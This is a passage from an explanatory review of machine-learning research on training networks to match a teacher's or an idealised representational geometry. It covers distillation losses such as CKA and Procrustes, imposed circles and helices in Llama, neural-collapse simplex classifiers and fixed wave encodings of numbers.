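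An untrained guide has no learned concepts to pass on, so any benefit has to come from its architecture. One possible explanation is that a deep network without residual connections tends to map all its inputs to similar activations, while the guide keeps their activations distinct. Matching the guide would then prevent this collapse, whatever the guide's detailed geometry. This explanation fits a further experiment, in which the 50-layer network still avoided its usual overfitting when the guide was removed after only 150 training steps.

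Better performance after matching is therefore not enough to show that the guide's learned geometry helped. The gain must also be compared with the gain from an untrained guide. In the language task, matching to a trained transformer lowered the recurrent network's perplexity by 29 points, while matching to an untrained one lowered it by 10, so much of the benefit in that task depended on what the guide had learned.

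The guides also influenced which mistakes the students made. Subramaniam and colleagues trained one fully connected network with a ResNet as its guide and another with a vision transformer. The two students' errors overlapped about as much as the two guides' errors did.

### Matching human judgements of similarity

A teacher's geometry can also come partly from people. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used people's judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out.

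1. They fitted an affine map to a vision model's activations for 1,854 objects, so that the similarities between them predicted people's choices and how uncertain people were. The adjusted model became the teacher.
2. They grouped ImageNet photographs into clusters by the teacher's activations, then drew sets of three, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each set, they converted the teacher's three pairwise similarities into probabilities and trained the student to produce the same ones. A penalty kept the student's weights close to their original values.

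This loss compares only different images, never an image with itself. Each image's activation may therefore have its own component, perpendicular to all the others, that moves it farther from every other image without increasing the loss. The loss thus determines which images are more alike, but not the full geometry of their activations.

The students improved most on comparisons between broad categories. Before training, they agreed with the majority of people on 36 to 57 per cent of these questions, where guessing gives 33. Afterwards they agreed on 66 to 69 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for an individual participant. The new geometry did little harm to other abilities. The models got better at classifying images from one example per class in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.

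Models trained with different objectives had dissimilar representations at first and much more similar ones after this training. *TextTeacher* (2026) reports a related effect in vision, where adding a text-based loss made the deeper layers of models trained from different random seeds more alike. Training toward a common target can therefore produce similarity that ordinary training did not.

### Language models as students

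Training a student to match its teacher's activations can improve language models, but the reported gains are modest. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes an experiment on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and pruned versions of it as students. Students that matched both outputs and activations scored 2 to 3 per cent higher than students that matched only outputs. Because the students were pruned from the teacher, they probably already shared much of its geometry.

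*Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) compared several losses on BERT and on OPT, an older family of language models from Meta. On classification tasks, the Procrustes distance produced better students than CKA or a learned projection. On instruction following, both it and a direct comparison of inner-product tables did better than CKA. The improvements were at most 2 percentage points.

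They also argue that a learned projection or CKA can fail to preserve the teacher's geometry even at zero loss. For the projection, they prove that a perfect match generally preserves the inner products only if the projection itself preserves lengths and angles. Their argument about CKA is weaker. It replaces the teacher's table of inner products K with

(1 − ε)·K + ε·J

where J is a table of ones. This corresponds to shrinking the whole arrangement by a factor of √(1 − ε) and shifting it by √ε in a new direction. The angles seen from the origin change, but a circle of months remains a circle. For a template with a free centre and radius, CKA is right to ignore this change.

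### High scores without the content

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of each similarity score by removing the network and its task. They started with a table of random numbers and adjusted the numbers directly to maximise one score between the table and recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they tested how well a linear classifier could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the table.

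In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. Even with CKA close to 1, which of the two they were attending to was harder to decode from the optimised table than from the recordings. In another dataset, the score at which the classifier came close to its accuracy on the recordings ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure, so no single score counted as good enough.

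The cause is the order in which optimisation recovers the principal components. All the measures they examined led it to the largest components first, but optimising CKA left the small ones until the score was already high. Cloos and colleagues derive what happens when noise of equal variance replaces component k. With λᵢ for the variance of component i, the scores become approximately

CKA ≈ Σ\_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

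Procrustes similarity ≈ Σ\_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

In the earlier example, a layer has ten components of variance 10 and two of variance 1, and the two small ones hold the months. If noise replaces both, CKA is still 0.998 and Procrustes similarity is 0.980. A student that has learned everything else could therefore reduce a CKA loss by only 0.002 by learning the months. The student's own task could easily outweigh such a small gain.

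Cloos and colleagues mostly use an angular version of the Procrustes score,

1 − (2/π) · arccos(S)

where S is the Procrustes similarity. This score drops to 0.87 in the same example, so it gives the student a much stronger reason to learn the months. The difference in scale also explains an apparent contradiction. *Contravariance Theory* proved that high CKA implies high Procrustes similarity, whereas Cloos and colleagues found that high CKA does not guarantee a high angular score.

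Their tables of numbers could take any values, and nothing rewarded keeping useful information. A real student also has to perform its task, which may force it to encode variables that the similarity loss neglects. But a designer can't count on this for a concept that the task rarely requires. As with the scores, the remedy is to compute the loss on the months alone.

### When the match conflicts with the student's needs

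A student may have too few dimensions to reproduce the teacher's geometry. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that two tables of inner products can be identical only if they have the same rank. A student with 768 coordinates therefore can't exactly match a teacher whose activations span 4,096 dimensions. The closest table it can produce keeps the teacher's 768 largest components and drops the rest, which may include those that represent the months. A template for the months needs only two dimensions, so width is a much smaller obstacle when the designer wants to match only that part of the geometry.

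The evidence that larger teachers are worse in practice is mixed. Tung and Mori trained a small network to recognise textures. Its error rate was 42.5 per cent without a teacher, 41.3 per cent with a medium-sized teacher and 41.8 per cent with a larger, more accurate one. On CIFAR-10, however, one of their student networks learned more from a teacher with 11 million parameters than from one with 2.2 million. Singh and colleagues found that larger encoders from the same family could be worse targets for image generators, but they attribute this to weaker spatial structure rather than size.

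The choice of layer to match also affects the result. Romero and colleagues warn that matching a deeper layer leaves the student less flexibility. Yu and colleagues saw this in a 24-layer generator, where matching the encoder at layer 8 gave an FID of 10.0 (lower is better) and matching it at layer 16 gave 12.1. The matched activations were better for recognising objects at layer 16, but Yu and colleagues suggest that the later layers need freedom to produce fine detail. Both results were much better than the 18.8 of a generator without REPA. Changing the weight of the matching loss made little difference.

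Training one network to match another's activations without also training its outputs can fail completely. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026), students trained only to reproduce the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 83,248, against about 18 for students that learned from its predictions. Guessing uniformly among Qwen3's tokens would give about 150,000. The matching loss still decreased during training, so a designer who watched only that loss would have missed the failure.

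### What a successful match proves

Successful training shows that the student's architecture can represent the teacher's geometry, to the precision that the loss measures, and that gradient descent can find it. It does not show that the student would have reached that geometry unaided. In REPA, for example, the ordinary generator remained far from DINOv2 after 7 million steps.

Matching the geometry under a penalty also doesn't prove that the student would keep it without the penalty. Subramaniam and colleagues showed that the benefit of a guide can last after the guide is removed, but from that point they tracked the student's training and validation loss, not its similarity to the guide. In FitNets, the second stage of training can change the matched activations. One could test whether the geometry lasts by removing the penalty partway through training and continuing to measure the distances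 among the months. If the circle persisted, the student's own task would at least be compatible with it.

In most of the experiments by Subramaniam and colleagues, students approached the geometry of untrained guides faster than that of trained ones. A random arrangement can thus be easier to copy than a learned one, so an easy match doesn't mean that the geometry is natural for the student. To show that a donor's circle of months suits a second model, researchers would also have to train that model on the same circle with the months in a scrambled order and find that this did more harm than the original order.

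## What happens when an idealised shape is imposed on a language model?

A designer can describe a shape, such as "the numbers lie on circles", and train the model towards a perfect version of it rather than towards a teacher's activations. Todd and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on month arithmetic and line breaking. The model received no feedback on its answers, so any improvement had to come from training on the shape.

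### Training on the shape alone

The first task consists of questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Feucht and colleagues found that Llama treats June as 6 and adds 4. Todd and colleagues used offsets of up to 95 months, producing 1,074 questions with sums from 2 to 96. The original model correctly answers every question with a sum of at most 12, but only 36.3 per cent of all questions.

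They froze the model and trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the existing ones. Their best adapter for this task had about 55,000 weights, all in the MLP of layer 4. The procedure had five steps.

1. Choose a layer and token. They chose the last token of the question at layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues had located the addition.
2. Choose a readout. They fitted linear probes on ordinary sums to find planes in which a number appears as an angle. They used planes with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and another four for the offset.
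3. Place the ideal points. In a plane with period T, the number v belongs at the angle 360°·v/T. With period 10, offsets of 4 and 14 both belong at 144°.
4. Fit the ideal circle to the original model's own averages once, by Procrustes alignment, and then keep the targets fixed.
5. Train the adapter to move the average activation for each number to its target, while controlling how widely the individual activations scatter around that average.

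The target for v is t(v) = c + α·r₀·Q·u(v), where u(v) is the ideal point, Q is the fitted rotation, and c and r₀ are the centre and radius of the original model's averages. With m(v) for the current average, the loss in each plane is

average over v of ‖m(v) − t(v)‖² / r₀² + λ·(σ/σ₀ − τ)²

Here σ is the typical distance of individual activations from their average, and σ₀ is that distance before training. The reported model used α = 1.45 and τ = 1.25, so the circles had to grow by 45 per cent and the scatter by only 25 per cent. This separates the numbers more clearly. The loss does not contain the answer or the sum.

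The scatter term matters most when the loss pulls every activation towards the target. The average squared distance to the target equals the squared distance from the group's average to the target plus the group's variance, σ², so this loss also shrinks each group towards a single point. With this loss, accuracy was 45.0 per cent without the scatter term and up to 69.6 per cent with it. When the loss moved only the averages, removing the term lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

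### Months and line breaks

Todd and colleagues trained on questions with sums up to 24 and tested on all of them. The table compares their adapter with ordinary training, which rewards the correct month.

| Training | All questions | Sums up to 24 | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| On answers, all weights | 63.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 42.2% |
| On answers, best adapter | 71.9% | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
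| On ideal circles, best adapter | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

Training on circles was less accurate than training on answers for sums close to the training range, and more accurate for distant ones. The overall difference of 1.4 points means little, because the accuracy of the circle-trained adapter varied by about 4 points between seeds and both results are the best of many configurations. When the researchers chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8 per cent. When the adapter's layer and size were the same for both methods, training on circles was more accurate in 61 of 85 comparisons.

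For line breaks, they wrapped text to widths of up to 300 characters and measured how far the model's first predicted break fell from the right place. The target was a helix at layer 5,

u(v) = (cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155)

where v is the number of characters since the last break. After training on widths up to 150, the mean error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training lowered it to 4.6. Most of the gap between the two methods came from texts with few earlier lines to show the width. With five or more, it was only about 0.4 characters.

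A closer fit to the ideal helix did not mean better line breaks. Training on the helix raised the ideal helix's share of the variance from 69 to 93 per cent. Ordinary training raised it only to 73 per cent but gave the lowest error.

The helix also described only the range of counts the researchers had measured. For counts up to 300, it accounted for 18 per cent of the variance in the original model and 34 per cent after training on the helix, because higher counts do not make a second turn in these three dimensions. This fits the earlier suspicion that the period of about 155 comes from testing on lines of 150 characters.

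### The cleaned shape barely helps the original model

If the neater circles directly caused the improvement, copying them into the original model should reproduce it. Todd and colleagues ran the original and trained models on the same questions and replaced the original's coordinates in the eight planes with the trained model's. The original model's accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. In the line-breaking task, copying the helix coordinates lowered the error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

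They then copied the 16 directions at layer 18 in which the two models' activations differed most, and accuracy rose to 68.9 per cent. These directions mainly encode the sum. Replacing their content with the average for all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5 per cent accuracy, while using the average for all questions with the same offset gave 22.2 per cent.

This suggests why the circles did so little on their own. They represent the two numbers to be added, but the activation at that point already contains the sum, so correcting the numbers there probably comes too late. Training works differently because the adapter is in layer 4. To make the circles neater at layer 18, it has to change what the layers in between compute, which evidently gives the model a cleaner sum too.

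The circles also leave out information the model needs. Offsets of 3 and 23 have the same position on all four circles, because they differ by 20, which is a multiple of every period. But 3 months after June is September, and 23 months after June is May. To get both right, the model has to distinguish the offsets by something outside the template.

For line breaks, the improvement was spread across more directions. Copying the 16 most different directions at layer 5 raised the error to 16.1 characters, while copying 1,024 of the 4,096 lowered it to 9.3. Deleting the three dimensions of the helix readout from the original model had little effect at widths up to 150, but deleting the three largest components of the averages raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. The probes had therefore found dimensions from which the count is easy to read, but the model depended much more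 on other dimensions.

Training towards a template can improve a model's behaviour even if the model hardly depends on the coordinates that the template fixes. But copying a cleaned circle makes only small corrections, so it is a weaker test of that dependence than moving a number to a different place on the circle.

### How much of the gain comes from the shape?

Todd and colleagues also trained adapters towards other targets.

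| Target | Months accuracy | Line-break error (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Ideal circles or helix | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| The model's own averages, enlarged to the same size | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Points evenly spaced on a line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| The number itself, read by a linear probe | 45.9% | 7.9 |
| Ideal shape in randomly chosen dimensions | 28.4% | 10.6 |
| Ideal circles with the numbers shuffled | 10.2% | not reported |

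With shuffled targets, accuracy on month arithmetic was close to the 8.3 per cent expected from guessing, so the correct arrangement matters, as does the choice of planes. But the full set of circles was not essential. Training with period 2 alone, which only separates odd from even numbers, gave 63.0 per cent. Using more than six periods gave worse results than that.

The helix contributed less. A probe trained to read the character count, with no curve imposed, came within 0.6 characters of the helix's error. Even a helix in random dimensions gave nearly half the improvement. The researchers also imposed an ideal helix on the three largest components of the averages, which the model did depend on, and the error barely changed, at 13.2 characters.

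In both tasks, the ideal shape worked better than the model's own averages at the same size. This is a reason to idealise a donor's measured shape before using it as a template, although the comparison involved only one model.

### Effects on other abilities

The month adapter did almost no harm to the model's performance on other tests. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 65.4 to 65.5 per cent, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.5 to 52.0 per cent. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 7.75.

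The helix did more harm. MMLU fell to 62.5 per cent, GSM8K fell to 49.8 per cent, and perplexity rose to 7.94, compared with 64.9 per cent, 52.5 per cent and 7.80 after ordinary training on line breaks. Both line-breaking adapters had the same size, position and training text, so the extra harm came from the helix loss. One possible reason is that this loss constrains every token, even where position in the line is irrelevant, whereas the month loss applies only at the end of a question.

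Both experiments use a small adapter to impose a shape on a finished model. They do not show the drawbacks of imposing one throughout pretraining, or of imposing many at once.

### What carried over from Claude to Llama

Todd and colleagues took the layer, probes, period, centre, size and orientation from Llama, rather than using the measurements of Claude's counting curve as a target. They took from the Claude work only the idea that a model counts characters along something like a helix. The account of month arithmetic originally came from Llama.

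The results therefore support using an idealised description of a model to train that model. To test a donor's template, one could measure the distances between character counts in another model, such as Gemma-2, and use them as Llama's target. One could then compare the resulting error with the errors of 7.3 characters with the ideal helix and 9.0 with Llama's own averages.

### Fixing a classifier to a regular simplex

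Image classifiers suggest a template that doesn't have to be taken from another model. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that late in training, the last-layer activations for each class converge towards a single point. The points for different classes move as far apart as possible and form a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far from the centre and from one another. With K classes, the cosine between any two points, measured from the centre, is −1/(K − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes the points are 96° apart. The classifier's output vectors form the same shape.

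Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, proved that in a simplified model, where the last activations can take any values, the regular simplex is the only optimal solution, up to rotation and scale. They also fixed the output vectors to a simplex and trained only the rest of the network. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this network was as accurate as a fully trained one. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, fixing these vectors would remove 8 per cent of the trained parameters of ResNet-50 and 53 per cent of those of ShuffleNet, a much smaller network.

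The template's orientation can still matter, even though it doesn't come from a model. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) compares learned output vectors with two alternatives, a simplex in a fixed orientation and a simplex that is repeatedly rotated to fit the network's current activations. The table gives the median test accuracy of five runs after 200 passes through the data.

| Dataset and network | Learned | Fixed simplex | Simplex turned to fit |
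|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.0% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 90.3% | 72.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-13 | 67.5% | 62.8% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.0% | 61.5% | 65.4% |

The fixed simplex worked in some runs of the second row and failed in others, with test accuracies from 57 to 91 per cent. Training accuracy was 79 per cent in the median run and 60 per cent in the worst, roughly what one would expect if the network had failed to learn two of the ten classes in the median run and four in the worst. Rotating the simplex to fit removed the problem. On ImageNet, the rotated simplex's advantage was mainly speed, since a learned classifier had reached 65.5 per cent after 350 passes in earlier work.

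Refitting also takes computation. Passing gradients through the fitting step raised memory use from 2.6 to 18.9 gigabytes for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. In small tests, treating the fitted orientation as a constant worked about as well and used only 2.7 gigabytes.

A regular simplex would be a poor template for the months, because it places January as far from July as from February. A simplex of K points also needs K − 1 dimensions, so a language model with 4,096 coordinates cannot arrange a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens this way. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the shape ignores the structure of the data. Ignoring that structure can make a layer less useful for other tasks. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) freezes two layers as simplexes to make them better at detecting unfamiliar inputs and worse at transferring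 to new tasks.

The simplex shows that a template can come from theory, but networks also approach this shape when it isn't imposed. The simplex is therefore weak evidence about templates that networks would not reach without being constrained.

### Writing numbers as fixed waves

Number encodings are a better test of that. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned embeddings of numbers with fixed sine and cosine values. The idea came from the periodic number embeddings of pretrained models, but the encoding doesn't use any model's coordinates. Each number becomes one token that encodes its position on circles with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The number 18 lies at 288° on the first circle and about 65° on the second. To produce a number, the network outputs two coordinates per digit, and the nearest of ten points on a circle gives the digit.

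Zhou and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of Llama-3.2-1B from random weights on arithmetic alone.

| Number encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Time per pass, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed waves | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 3 min 18 s |
| One token per digit | 99.9% | 99.7% | 81.2% | 11 min 48 s |
| Llama's usual tokens | 97.9% | 91.7% | 8.1% | 6 min 46 s |
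| One direction, scaled by the number | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0% | 3 min 17 s |

For decimal addition, models using the wave encoding needed 6,400 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while those using several tokens per number needed 409,600. Some of this advantage comes from using one token per number and predicting all digits at once. To isolate the effect of the waves, the researchers also tested a single-token encoding that stored each digit directly in one coordinate. It reached at most 99.3 per cent accuracy after 100 passes through the training data, and the wave encoding did better after six.

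When the imposed waves had a base period of 5 instead of 10, accuracy was below 5 per cent on every task, because 2 and 7 then had the same position. A base period of 7 was no better.

Two experiments suggest that a template can help even where networks don't converge on it. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add single-token numbers, and the strongest periods varied from run to run. In a similar setting, Zhou and colleagues used an encoding with suitable periods and got perfect addition. They did not add the encoding to pretrained language models, leaving that for future work.

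The waves suit addition because the network can add numbers by adding angles, as in the clock procedure, without carrying digits. For 18 + 7, the angles on the first circle are 288° and 252°. Their sum, less a full turn, is 180°, the position of 5. On the second circle, the angles are 64.8° and 25.2°, which add up to 90°, the position of 25.

Multiplication has no such shortcut. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) argue that a network has to recover the digits from the waves, multiply them, carry, and convert the result back into waves. They trained small language models on text, comparisons and arithmetic together, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The model learned addition with fixed waves but struggled with multiplication and division, whereas it was nearly perfect at all three with an encoding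 based on binary digits. *FoNE* got its high multiplication score with much shorter numbers and by training on one task at a time.

Kreitner and colleagues also tried applying the waves to the logarithm of each number. This makes multiplication simple but removes the shortcut for addition, and their attempts to combine the two encodings failed. A template chosen for one computation can therefore make another harder, so testing it on a single task may miss many of its drawbacks.

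An advantage of fixed number encodings and fixed classifiers over a shape imposed in a middle layer is that the network cannot bypass them. In *FoNE*, the waves are the network's only information about which number it has received. Likewise, a classifier with fixed output vectors has to produce its answer through those vectors.
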